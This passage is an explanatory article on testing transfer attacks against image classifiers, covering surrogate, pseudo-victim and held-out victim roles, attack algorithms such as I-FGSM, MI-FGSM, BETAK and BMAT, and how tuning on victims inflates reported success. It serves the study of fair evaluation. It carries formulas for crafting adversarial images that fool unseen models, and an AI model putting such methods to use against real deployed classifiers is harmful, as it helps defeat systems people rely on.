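# Testing transfer attacks with pseudo-victim and held-out victim models

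## Transfer attacks and the roles models play in testing them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered very slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Usually the attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts a person would barely notice, and a classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. Random noise is far less likely to cause an error, even when it is much larger than the attacker's alteration, so the attacker needs some knowledge of how models respond to inputs.

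An attacker can get that knowledge from a model other than the one under attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered photographs and pointed a phone running an image-recognition app at them. The app recognised a clean picture of a washing machine but misclassified the altered versions, which the researchers had made without access to the app's model. Adversarial examples computed on one model often fool another, a property called transferability. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a model they hold, the surrogate, and uses them against a victim model they cannot inspect.

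In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's architecture and parameters, and so can compute gradients, which show how the model's error would change if each pixel changed a little. A black-box attacker lacks this information. Some black-box attacks send queries to the victim and use the scores or labels it returns, but a transfer attack sends none. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) states the usual assumption in transfer papers, which is that the attacker knows the victim's training data and nothing else. In practice, the victim and the attacker's own model have usually both been trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs.

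The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how far the attacker may alter the input. Most papers apply it to each pixel value separately. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 16/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 16. Kurakin et al. went no higher than 16/255 in their later experiments because people see such changes as slight noise, if at all. Li et al. use 8/255. Success rates measured under different budgets are not comparable, since a larger budget makes almost any attack stronger.

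An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the victim gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. The difference matters on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack can succeed by making the victim mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

### The iterative sign-gradient attack

The basic method is the iterative fast gradient sign method, or I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative method". Starting from the clean image $x_0 = x$ with true label $y$, it repeats one step:

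$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the surrogate and $L$ is its loss, which grows as the surrogate becomes more wrong about the label. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows which direction to move each pixel value to increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same small amount α. The operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ then clips any value outside the budget. FGSM, the earlier one-step version of this attack, moves each value by the full budget at once.

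To score an attack, researchers feed the finished adversarial examples to the victim and count its mistakes. If $A$ is the set of adversarial examples and $f$ now stands for the victim, the attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x_i^{adv} \in A} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the victim is wrong and 0 otherwise. For a targeted attack, the condition becomes that the victim outputs the chosen class. The untargeted formula has a small trap in it: an image that the victim misread before anyone touched it counts as a success. Careful studies therefore use a clean-correct subset, meaning images that every compared model classifies correctly before the attack. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, drew 1,000 such images for their seven models. Li and colleagues drew 5,000,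 and report the victim's remaining accuracy instead of the success rate, partly so that others can add victims later without rebuilding the subset.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests many published attacks under the same set-up. The surrogate is ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes a picture through small local filters. The budget is 16/255, and the untargeted attacks take 10 steps of 1.6/255 on 1,000 images. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the attacks. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are also convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and compare the patches with one another. Models that share a basic design form an architecture family.

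| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM (with momentum) | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |

I-FGSM fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, almost every time but does poorly on the other models. Wang and his co-authors attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation exploits quirks of ResNet-50 that other models lack. The gap alone isn't conclusive, because a victim might be harder to fool. The first row is better evidence, because the one-step attack fools the surrogate only half the time but beats the ten-step I-FGSM on every other model in the table.

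The momentum variant, MI-FGSM, comes from Dong and colleagues. It keeps a running sum of past gradients and follows the sign of the sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(f(x_t), y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step, and with μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM. Dividing each new gradient by its total size keeps one large gradient from dominating the others. The idea is that a plain iterative attack gets stuck in small regions of the input space where only the surrogate is fooled, and that a steadier direction moves the image past them. When Dong's group raised the number of steps from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's success rate on unseen models gradually fell, while the momentum version's stayed high.

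They also suggest that some of what looks like less overfitting may just be the effect of larger perturbations, which is hard to rule out from these figures. A pixel that keeps changing direction ends up well short of its limit. Momentum keeps pixels moving steadily towards that limit, so it produces larger perturbations within the same budget. The one-step attack does too, because it moves nearly every pixel the full distance.

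Success on the surrogate predicts very little about success on other models. In the 2026 benchmark, two targeted attacks, Self-University and Learn to Transform, both reach the chosen class on 100% of images on ResNet-50. On ViT, Self-University succeeds on 0.9% of images, while Learn to Transform, which selects image transformations during the attack, succeeds on 41.5%.

Papers usually report a new attack's gain, which is its success rate minus a baseline's on the same victims, in percentage points. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to I-FGSM, gains 21.4 points over it on VGG-16 and 7.0 on ViT. Many later attacks build on MI-FGSM. A method's back-end is the optimiser and input augmentations (such as random resizing and shifting) that it builds on.

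### Surrogate, pseudo-victim, held-out victim

An attacker with only one surrogate model cannot tell whether a perturbation will transfer to other models. The obvious remedy is to test it on a second known model. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2024) call such a model a pseudo-victim in *Advancing Generalized Transfer Attack with Initialization Derived Bilevel Optimization*. Their results table covers nine models, with asterisks marking the two that served as pseudo-victims. Li's benchmark calls the equivalent models "validation" models. The role is still in use under other names, such as the "pseudo-surrogate" in a new attack by Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), described in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*.

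Models play three roles in testing a transfer attack. The researcher uses gradients from the surrogate (some papers say "substitute" or "source") to craft the adversarial example. A pseudo-victim is a known model, other than the surrogate, that stands in for the unknown victim while the researcher optimises, tunes or selects the attack. A held-out victim is used only for the final measurement, so it influences no choice about the attack.

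A model's role depends on how it was used, and the paper's label for it can mislead. In the momentum paper, Dong's group chose μ by crafting examples on Inception-v3 with values from 0 to 2 and measuring their success on three black-box models, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152. Success peaked around μ = 1.0, the value used in the main results, where the same three models appear as black-box victims. "Black-box" is accurate because the attack never used their gradients, but they are pseudo-victims because their results were used to choose μ. Three other models in the main results table were not used for that choice. They are robust models, meaning they were trained or equipped to resist adversarial inputs, and momentum roughly doubles I-FGSM's success on them as well (from 7.5% to 15.1% on one). The 2026 figures are stronger evidence that momentum helps on models not used for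 tuning, because it also helps on vision transformers, which did not exist when Dong's group chose its settings.

The scheme resembles the way machine learning divides its data. Researchers fit a model's parameters on training data, choose settings such as the learning rate on validation data, and measure final performance on test data. In 2017, Dong and colleagues compared finding an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogates as training data, and compared transferability to generalisation. The comparison can be extended by treating pseudo-victims as validation data and held-out victims as test data. It fits pseudo-victims least well. Some only help to choose a number like μ, but in the 2024 attack the pseudo-victims' gradients shape the perturbation for each image, which makes them closer to training data.

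Both models and images can be split between tuning and testing. Li and colleagues tuned each attack's settings with ten known models and 500 images separate from the test images. They then measured success on the test images against those ten models and 15 further victim models.

### Where the comparison with data breaks down

A machine learning test set may hold 50,000 images, which can be treated as independent draws from a larger population, but transfer attacks are tested on few victim models. The 2026 benchmark uses seven undefended models besides the surrogate as victims, and I-FGSM's success rate on them averages 19.6%. Each model's rate has a standard error of between 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points because it is measured on 1,000 images. But the claim of interest is about untested models, for which the sample size is seven. Even if the seven were independent random draws, the spread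 between them would give the average a standard error of about 4 points, and testing more images would not reduce it.

Comparing two attacks on the same victims helps, since a victim that resists one tends to resist the other. Momentum's gain over I-FGSM averages 14.7 points across the seven victims, with a standard error of about 2, calculated the same way. But this calculation treats the victims as seven independent measurements, and they look more like two, because the results cluster by architecture. The gains range from 19.7 to 21.4 points on the three convolutional victims and from 7.0 to 12.4 on the four transformers.

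Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, found such groupings on a larger scale. They crafted adversarial examples on each of 69 ImageNet classifiers and measured the similarity of each pair by how often each model's examples fooled the other. The models fell into ten clusters, and of 13 design features, the basic architecture contributed most to similarity. One cluster holds twelve models, including ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50 and Wide ResNet-50, so a researcher who tests on all four learns a good deal less than from testing on four dissimilar models. The study excluded models with unusual training and kept to a narrow range of accuracy, so the models people deploy may vary more than these 69.

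The last difficulty is that nobody draws victims at random. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, show how much theory would like them to be. They treat models as draws from a distribution and define the population risk $L_P(z)$ of an adversarial example $z$ as its expected loss over that distribution. An attacker can only compute the average loss over the $N$ surrogates at hand, $L_E(z)$. The transferability error is the shortfall from the best possible example $z^*$ within the budget, and the gap between the two risks bounds it:

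$$TE(z,\epsilon) = L_P(z^*) - L_P(z) \le 2 \sup_{z} \lvert L_P(z) - L_E(z) \rvert$$

This is ordinary learning theory with models in place of data points, except that the theory assumes independent draws, and surrogates trained on the same images aren't independent. Yao's group can drop the assumption, but their bound then includes a penalty for how much the surrogates depend on one another. The bound's other term has a factor of $1/\sqrt{N}$, which shrinks it as surrogates are added, but the penalty lacks this factor.

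The mathematics also assumes that a population of models exists, but it's unclear what that population would be for real victims. Li and colleagues sensibly took popular models from a public code library, but a company's private classifier is not a random draw from that library. An average over held-out victims describes those victims, and applying it to others requires an argument about how similar they are.

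### Three things that can overfit

In this literature, "overfitting" usually means that a single perturbation fits its surrogate too closely, as the I-FGSM figures show. This happens separately for each image, and testing the perturbation on any other model can reveal it.

An attack's settings can also overfit to the pseudo-victims used to tune them. The perturbations may still transfer well to held-out victims, but part of the advantage measured during tuning is lost. A sign of this is shrinkage, the drop in an attack's gain over its baseline from pseudo-victims to held-out victims. If an attack beats its baseline by 20 points on pseudo-victims and 12 on held-out victims, its gain has shrunk by 8 points. Overfitting is only one possible cause, since the held-out victims may also be harder to attack.

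In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang, Katsman and colleagues give some idea of how much an attack gains from being tuned on its victims. Their attack disturbs an internal layer of the surrogate, and someone has to choose which one. They compare a layer picked from measurements on the surrogate alone with the layer that proved best on the victims. For three of their four surrogates, the two choices are the same for every victim. With GoogLeNet as the surrogate, the layer chosen using the victims lowers their accuracy by up to 7.3 points more. Even the surrogate-only rule depends partly on the victims, because the researchers arrived at it by noticing which layers transferred best to these same models.

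The slowest kind of overfitting occurs across a whole research field. If every paper must beat earlier ones on the same few victims, published methods will tend to suit those victims, even when each team tunes honestly. Victim lists have changed slowly. Five of the nine models in the 2024 results table were among the seven in the 2017 momentum paper, and four of those five are among the ten classification victims of the 2026 bilevel attack. Li and colleagues warn that testing only on ResNet and Inception models, as many earlier papers did, leads to different conclusions about which attacks are best. Weak baselines may explain part of this. Wang and colleagues find that several later gradient-based attacks fail to beat an older one, and they blame unfair comparisons. Splitting models into pseudo-victims and held-out victims within one paper doesn't prevent field-wide overfitting, because a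 model held out from one attack's development can still have influenced which kinds of attack researchers pursued over the previous nine years.

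## Attacks that optimise through a pseudo-victim

Dong's group used three black-box models to choose one number, the decay factor μ. Some attackers use a pseudo-victim more extensively, computing its gradients for every image and using them to shape the perturbation. The attacker perturbs the image using the surrogate, checks how well the result transfers to the pseudo-victim, and corrects the perturbation before trying it on a real victim.

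### Rehearsals borrowed from meta-learning

In meta-learning, researchers train a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. Each task has a training part and a test part, and the researchers optimise the test result after training. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack*, carried this over to perturbations, with models in place of data. Their attacker owns ten ImageNet classifiers. In each round the attacker draws six at random, takes several sign-gradient steps against five of them together, and then takes one step against the sixth, which plays the unseen victim. The attacker keeps only that last step:

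$$x_{i+1} = x_i + (x_{i,mt} - x_{i,K})$$

Here $x_i$ is the image at the start of round $i$, $x_{i,K}$ is the image after $K$ steps against the five models, and $x_{i,mt}$ is the image after the extra step against the sixth model. The steps against the five models only determine where the attacker measures the sixth model's gradient. The next round starts with a fresh draw, and the full attack has 40 rounds.

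To explain why this should help, Yuan's group considers a single step of size α against the five models, with loss $L_{tr}$, followed by a look at the sixth model's loss, $L_{te}$. To first order,

$$L_{te}\big(x + \alpha \nabla L_{tr}(x)\big) \approx L_{te}(x) + \alpha\, \nabla L_{tr}(x) \cdot \nabla L_{te}(x)$$

The last term is large when the two gradients point the same way, so maximising the expression favours images at which a change that works against the five models also works against the sixth. The group also compared its finished perturbations with the gradients of three models outside the ten. The cosine similarities are slightly positive (0.07 to 0.11), while those of an ordinary ensemble attack are slightly negative. This is weak support for the explanation, because the ensemble attack's perturbations fool the same three models more than 96% of the time despite pointing slightly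 against their gradients.

The success rates are better evidence. On six other models, the strongest untargeted version averages 94.7%, against 92.1% for an ensemble attack on all ten classifiers. In a targeted test on five of the six, optimising through a pseudo-victim raises average success from 19.4% to 47.9%. Both attackers have the same ten models, so extra models can't explain the difference. Extra computing might, but a version limited to ten rounds, which takes about as long as the ensemble attack, still averages 94.0% in the untargeted test. The six models aren't strictly held out, however, because Yuan and colleagues also tested different numbers of rounds and steps on them before recommending settings.

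An attack can rehearse transfer with a single surrogate model. Fang, Li and colleagues (2021) use only one in *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack*, arguing that several are hard to obtain. Each task pairs a copy of the image, randomly resized and padded about half the time, with a random change to how gradients flow back through the surrogate's layers. This change doesn't affect the surrogate's predictions. They use 20 tasks to craft a temporary perturbation and another 10 to test it, then update the image with the gradients from both groups. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack's average success rate is 86.7% against ordinary victims and 46.2% against four robust ones. Without the split into two groups, the rates drop to 74.4% and 28.6%.

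*Query-efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used meta-learning earlier than both of these attacks. It collected gradients from a set of known classifiers and trained a separate model to predict such gradients. The attacker then fine-tunes that model by querying the real victim, so the method, unlike the other two, is not a transfer attack.

### BETAK: learning where to start

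An iterative attack usually starts from the clean image or from random noise. BETAK, a 2024 attack by Liu and colleagues, is designed to learn a better starting point for each image. They set this up as a bilevel problem, with one optimisation nested inside another.

Write $L_{sur}(\phi)$ for the surrogate's loss on the image with perturbation $\phi$ added. The inner problem is the familiar one of maximising $L_{sur}(\phi)$ within the budget, but the attacker begins from a chosen perturbation δ:

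$$\phi_0 = \delta, \qquad \phi_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(\phi_k + \alpha \nabla L_{sur}(\phi_k)\big), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1$$

The outer problem is to find the δ from which this inner attack ends up doing the most damage to $N$ pseudo-victims, with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L_{pv}\big(\phi_K(\delta)\big), \qquad L_{pv} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n$$

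The inner update has no sign function, unlike I-FGSM. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so its derivative is zero and the attacker would learn nothing by differentiating through it. Without it, the chain rule gives the effect of the start on the final pseudo-victim loss, which is called the hypergradient:

$$\nabla_\delta L_{pv}\big(\phi_K(\delta)\big) = \left(\frac{\partial \phi_K}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi L_{pv}(\phi_K), \qquad \frac{\partial \phi_K}{\partial \delta} = \prod_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(I + \alpha \nabla^2 L_{sur}(\phi_k)\big)$$

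The product on the right, with the factors for later steps on the left, holds when no pixel value hits the budget's limit. It contains second derivatives of the surrogate's loss, which software can handle by backpropagating through the stored inner steps. The attacker then moves δ by a small sign step along the hypergradient and runs the inner attack again. After $T$ such rounds, the attacker runs an ordinary attack on the surrogate from the learned start.

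The formula also shows how close BETAK is to the 2021 rehearsal. With one inner step, the hypergradient is $\nabla L_{pv}(\phi_1)$ plus a correction, $\alpha \nabla^2 L_{sur}(\delta)\,\nabla L_{pv}(\phi_1)$. Yuan's update uses only the first term. If the correction is small, BETAK's outer loop is nearly a sign-gradient attack on the pseudo-victims, with the gradient taken at a point that the surrogate has shifted. In the untargeted experiments, the outer loop learns the starting perturbation in ten steps of 1.6/255 under a budget of 8/255, so five steps in the same direction can use up the whole budget before the final attack begins.

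There is one more rule, which looks backwards at first. The attacker doesn't differentiate through all $K$ inner steps, but stops at

$$\tilde K = \arg\min_{1 \le k \le K} L_{pv}\big(\phi_k(\delta)\big)$$

which is the step at which the pseudo-victims were fooled least. (The paper writes losses with a minus sign, so there the rule appears as a maximum.) The rule comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Gradient-based Bilevel Optimization with Non-convex Followers and Beyond*. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the last inner step may be nowhere near an optimum, or even near a point where the gradient vanishes. They prove that some step on the path comes close to such a point, with a remaining distance that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$, but the proof doesn't identify the step. Improving the worst step raises the floor under all of them, including the unknown good one.

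Stopping early also saves computing. In BETAK's ablation, backpropagation takes less time at $K = 20$ with truncation than at $K = 10$ without it. Truncation hardly affects success at $K = 10$, but the attack does best overall at $K = 20$ with truncation. Without truncation, it does worse on some victims at $K = 20$ than at $K = 10$.

Liu and colleagues also give a convergence guarantee for the outer problem. That problem contains only pseudo-victims, so the guarantee does not cover transfer to any other model. The paper uses the same symbol for pseudo-victims and real victims, which obscures this limit.

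### BMAT: adapting the surrogate as well

In BMAT, the 2026 successor, the surrogate changes too. Liu and colleagues start from the observation that robust surrogates tend to yield more transferable perturbations. Instead of training a robust model in advance, they let the surrogate's weights ω defend against the perturbation while the attack is running:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \min_{\omega}\; G(\phi, \omega), \qquad G(\phi,\omega) = L_{sur}(\phi;\omega) + \tau L_{sur}(0;\omega)$$

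The attacker updates the perturbation to raise the surrogate's loss and the surrogate's weights to lower it. The second term, the loss on the clean image, keeps the surrogate from resisting the attack by losing its ability to classify. A single backward pass gives the gradients for both φ and ω, so the adaptation needs no extra passes. The attacker restores the original weights at the start of each outer round.

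The outer problem has the same form as BETAK's, with a "pseudo-surrogate" in the pseudo-victim's place. The difference lies in the hypergradient. Storing every inner step takes a lot of memory: with the same number of backward passes, BETAK used 22.7 GB and BMAT 7.9 GB. BMAT avoids the storage with an implicit gradient, which needs only the end point of the inner loop:

$$\nabla_\delta L_{ps} \approx \big(\nabla^2_{\delta\phi} G\big)^{\top} h, \qquad \big(\nabla^2_{\phi\phi} G\big)\, h = \nabla_\phi L_{ps}$$

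$L_{ps}$ is the pseudo-surrogate's loss. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the matrix $\nabla^2_{\phi\phi} G$ has about 150,000 rows, too many to invert it in practice. The attacker instead solves for $h$ by conjugate gradients, an iterative method that only multiplies the matrix by vectors, and adds a small constant to the diagonal for stability.

The formula sits awkwardly with the problem, though. Implicit gradients are meant for cases where the outer variable appears in the inner objective, and δ doesn't appear in $G$. It only sets where the inner loop begins, and at a true optimum the starting point would stop mattering, at least locally. The paper does specify that it means the result of a few inner steps, and not an exact optimum. One way to make sense of the cross-derivative is to treat φ as δ plus a fixed displacement. The two matrices of second derivatives are then equal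 and, apart from the stabilising constant, cancel. What remains is the pseudo-surrogate's own gradient at the end of the inner loop, which is Yuan's 2021 update again. (The standard derivation also produces a minus sign that the paper's equation lacks.)

In the main experiments the pseudo-surrogate is Inception-v3, but Liu and colleagues also test a variant that needs no second architecture. It uses a Bayesian copy of the surrogate, an idea from Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. A Bayesian model has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The simplest version takes the trained weights $\hat w$ and adds Gaussian noise:

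$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat w, \sigma^2 I)$$

The attacker draws new weights at every step and maximises the average loss over the draws, as if attacking an unlimited ensemble of slightly different models. The noise in the weights must be small enough that each model still classifies well. On CIFAR-10, a data set of small images in ten classes, the worst of 100 draws classified 90.6% of test images correctly, compared with 91.7% for the original weights.

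With a ResNet-18 surrogate and a budget of 4/255, Li and colleagues used noise alone, without any further training, to raise I-FGSM's average success on six CIFAR-10 victims from 43.1% to 57.4%. Fine-tuning the surrogate to tolerate the noise raised the average to 79.0%, and estimating the shape of the distribution from data raised it to 83.4%. Fine-tuning requires data for the victim's task, which the usual threat model already allows.

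### Does a pseudo-victim count as extra access?

BETAK's pseudo-victims are white-box models, because the outer loop needs $\nabla L_{pv}$, and computing it requires their architecture and weights. If a real victim ran one of these models, the attack on it would be a white-box attack. Liu and colleagues write that the pseudo-victims "inherently satisfy the black-box attack nature", but this is true only of the inner loop, which doesn't use them. Yuan's group labels its ten sampled models as white-box, while Liu and colleagues count their two pseudo-victims as "victim models".

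Using a pseudo-victim is still legitimate, because the attacker sends the real victim no queries and learns nothing about it. An attacker who knows that the victim was trained on ImageNet can download Inception-v3 as easily as ResNet-50. For a specialised task with no public models, the attacker might have to train both the surrogate and the pseudo-victim, so Fang's objection about the resources needed for extra surrogates has some merit there.

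The attacker does have one more model, however, so the baseline should use it too. A suitable baseline is an ensemble attack that maximises the average loss of the surrogate and the pseudo-victims, with the same back-end. If BETAK beats this baseline, its nested structure is useful; otherwise, the second model explains the gain. Attacking the pseudo-victim alone is also worth testing, since it may simply be the better surrogate. BETAK's published comparisons include neither test, as the competing attacks all use only ResNet-50. Yuan's 2021 comparison is better designed in this respect.

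BMAT's paper states that its threat model is identical to that of a standard transfer attack, because the pseudo-surrogate can be the surrogate itself or a Bayesian copy. That holds for the single-surrogate variant, which strictly speaking has no pseudo-victim, but not for the main experiments with Inception-v3. A separate comparison tests both cases against DI-MI, a momentum attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. The comparison averages results over ten victims that don't include Inception-v3.

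| Attack | Models | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DI-MI | ResNet-50 | 39.5 |
| DI-MI with BMAT, fast | ResNet-50 and its Bayesian copy | 46.5 |
| DI-MI with BMAT, full | ResNet-50 and its Bayesian copy | 49.3 |
| DI-MI with BMAT | ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 | 49.4 |

The fast version of BMAT adapts the surrogate's weights only while learning the starting point, and the full version keeps adapting them during the final attack. With one surrogate, the fast version gains 7.0 points over DI-MI and the full version gains 9.7, so these gains don't come from a second architecture. The effect of adding Inception-v3 as a second model is less clear because the table doesn't label the last row as fast or full. Inception-v3 adds 2.8 points if that row is the fast version and 0.1 if it is the full one.

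DI-MI is also an easy baseline for the single-surrogate variant to beat, because a Bayesian surrogate improves transfer without bilevel optimisation. The same table has a closer match, DI-MI combined with the Bayesian attack of Li and colleagues, which averages 43.9%. The full single-surrogate BMAT beats this combination by 5.4 points, a little over half its lead over plain DI-MI. Liu and colleagues mention using Inception-v3 as the "ensemble model" for the Bayesian attack, so it may already draw on two architectures.

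The paper does run an ensemble baseline on a different task, semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image. The usual score is mIoU, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, and a stronger attack lowers it more. The ensemble attack, EBAD, and BMAT both get the convolutional network GCNet as their extra model. The table below averages the published scores over seven convolutional victims on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. Without an attack, the average is 78.4. Segformer is a transformer, and FCN is another convolutional network.

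| Attack | Models | Average mIoU (lower is stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Segformer | 32.2 |
| EBAD | Segformer and GCNet | 32.1 |
| Momentum | Segformer | 23.2 |
| BMAT | Segformer and GCNet | 12.0 |
| I-FGSM | FCN | 4.6 |
| Momentum | FCN | 4.2 |

BMAT roughly halves the score of the momentum attack on Segformer, and beats the ensemble attack, EBAD, by more. But EBAD's score is almost identical to that of I-FGSM on Segformer alone. That is hard to believe if GCNet has any real weight in the ensemble, because these victims do so badly against attacks from a convolutional surrogate. EBAD also seems to lack the momentum that BMAT's back-end uses. The last two rows suggest a tougher comparison. A plain momentum attack on FCN leaves the seven victims at 4.2, far below BMAT's 12.0, and GCNet belongs to the same architecture family as FCN. An attacker who had access to GCNet would probably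 have done better to attack it directly, without Segformer.

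## Tuning settings, stopping points and checkpoints without touching the final victims

A researcher can fit an attack to a victim without computing the victim's gradient, by trying several versions of the attack and keeping the one that fools the victim most often. The success rate on that victim then partly reflects the search. The same thing can happen when the researcher chooses the attack's settings, its number of steps, the surrogate, the surrogate's training checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), or the trained generator if the attack uses one. A real attacker makes these choices too, but has to make them using known models. A useful check for each choice is therefore whether someone with no access to the victim could have made it the same way.

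### Settings

In their 2023 benchmark, TA-Bench, Li and colleagues name ten models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and use each in turn as the surrogate. For every attack and surrogate, they try different settings on 500 tuning images, score each setting on the named models, and keep the best. They then run the attack on separate test images against the other nine named models, which are pseudo-victims, and against 15 further models, which are the only held-out victims. A real attacker could tune in the same way, since the ten models are public and the attacker knows which one is the surrogate.

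Separate images and separate models solve different problems. With 500 images and a success rate near 50%, each measurement has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the winning setting has probably had some luck. Testing on new images removes that luck, but a setting that happens to suit one victim, such as Inception-v3, will still suit it on the next 5,000 images.

In *Going Further*, for example, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained a ResNet-50 surrogate on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training data) and attacked ten victims with the checkpoint from each epoch. Some victims were easiest to fool with a checkpoint from epoch 31 or 35, and others with one from epoch 62 or 67. A researcher who picks the epoch using one victim learns which epoch works best against that victim, and can find out whether it also works best against many others only by testing other models.

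TA-Bench also has a small leak. Li's group chose its stronger back-end, which combines momentum with random noise, dropped patches, resizing and shifting, by a grid search over the ten named models. The best combination left victims with an average accuracy of 42.42%, and the same figure appears as the baseline in the main results, so the search seems to have used the test images as well as the same models. This can have made little difference, because the next two combinations scored 42.45% and 42.46%, and the search did not use the 15 further victims.

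Image size is easier to overlook. Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop an image before classifying it, and the attacker doesn't know how. If a researcher skips that step, or crafts the image at the victim's exact size and crop, the attack looks stronger than it would in practice. When Li and colleagues restored each victim's usual processing, the victims' average accuracy against I-FGSM with a ResNet-50 surrogate rose from 86.16% to 87.79%.

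Tuning can also be automatic. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability*, present an attack called PAS, which changes how strongly gradients flow back along different paths through the surrogate. Each path has a weight, and Γ stands for the whole set of weights. PAS scores a candidate Γ by the share of $N$ tuning images on which a one-step attack fools a single validation model:

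$$s(\Gamma) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ f_{val}\big(x_i + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f_{sur,\Gamma}(x_i), y_i)\big) \neq y_i \Big\}$$

Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, runs for a set number of trials. The attacker then fixes the best Γ and runs the full attack on the test images. The validation model is VGG19, which is not among the victims in the main results table, so tuning stays separate from those victims. The attacker has to download one extra model, but PAS needs only its predicted labels. Although PAS is tuned on a single convolutional pseudo-victim, it transfers to another architecture family. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, PAS fools the vision transformer ViT on 50.3% of images, compared with 11.7% for SGM, an earlier attack that weakens some of the same paths by a fixed factor.

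Some researchers avoid tuning. *RobustBlack* (2024) tests ten transfer attacks against defended models and keeps most settings at the defaults in the published code. Using defaults avoids new tuning on the final victims, but the defaults may have been tuned on the same models earlier. For example, the usual decay factor for MI-FGSM, 1.0, comes from a search on three models that later papers still use as victims. Defaults may also suit an older surrogate better than the one under test, which can make a baseline weaker than it should be.

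Published plots of how success varies with a setting are harder to judge. Liu and colleagues plot how BMAT's results on seven convolutional segmentation models, which they call victims, vary with three of its settings. The attack does relatively well when τ, the weight on the surrogate's clean-image loss, is 0.1 or 0.5. The seven models are pseudo-victims if these curves guided the choice of τ, but not if Liu's group had already fixed τ and drew the curves afterwards to explain the attack. The curves look the same either way, so a paper needs to state whether the setting was fixed before they were drawn.

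### When to stop

Most papers run untargeted attacks for a conventional number of steps, usually ten. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) ran attacks for much longer and found that the convention can be badly wrong. In a targeted test against DenseNet201, MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing, rose from below 20% success to nearly 80%, then fluctuated between 70% and 80%. But in an untargeted test against a robust version of Inception-v3, another momentum variant peaked at around ten steps.

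The attacker can't see either curve and can only measure the surrogate, which is a poor guide. Success on the surrogate reaches 100% almost immediately, long before success on the victim stops rising. The surrogate's loss is no better, since in the robust Inception-v3 test it kept growing after the attack had passed its peak. Suya's group recommends running attacks until success levels off, which is good advice for an evaluator but doesn't tell an attacker when to stop. They leave finding a better predictor to future research. Until then, the practical substitute is success on a pseudo-victim.

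Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, took a different route. They noticed that MI-FGSM transfers best at an intermediate step, and wanted to compare attacks without an arbitrary cut-off. So they ran each attack for 100 steps on 1,000 images and chose the step by leave-one-out validation, a rule that *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) had already set out. Let $x_i^t$ be image $i$ after $t$ steps of the attack, $y_i$ its true label, and $C(\cdot)$ the label that the victim assigns. The rule uses image $i$ as it stands after $t_i^*$ steps, where

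$$t_i^* = \arg\max_{t}\; \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i' \neq i} \mathbb{1}\big[C(x_{i'}^{t}) \neq y_{i'}\big]$$

and the reported success rate is

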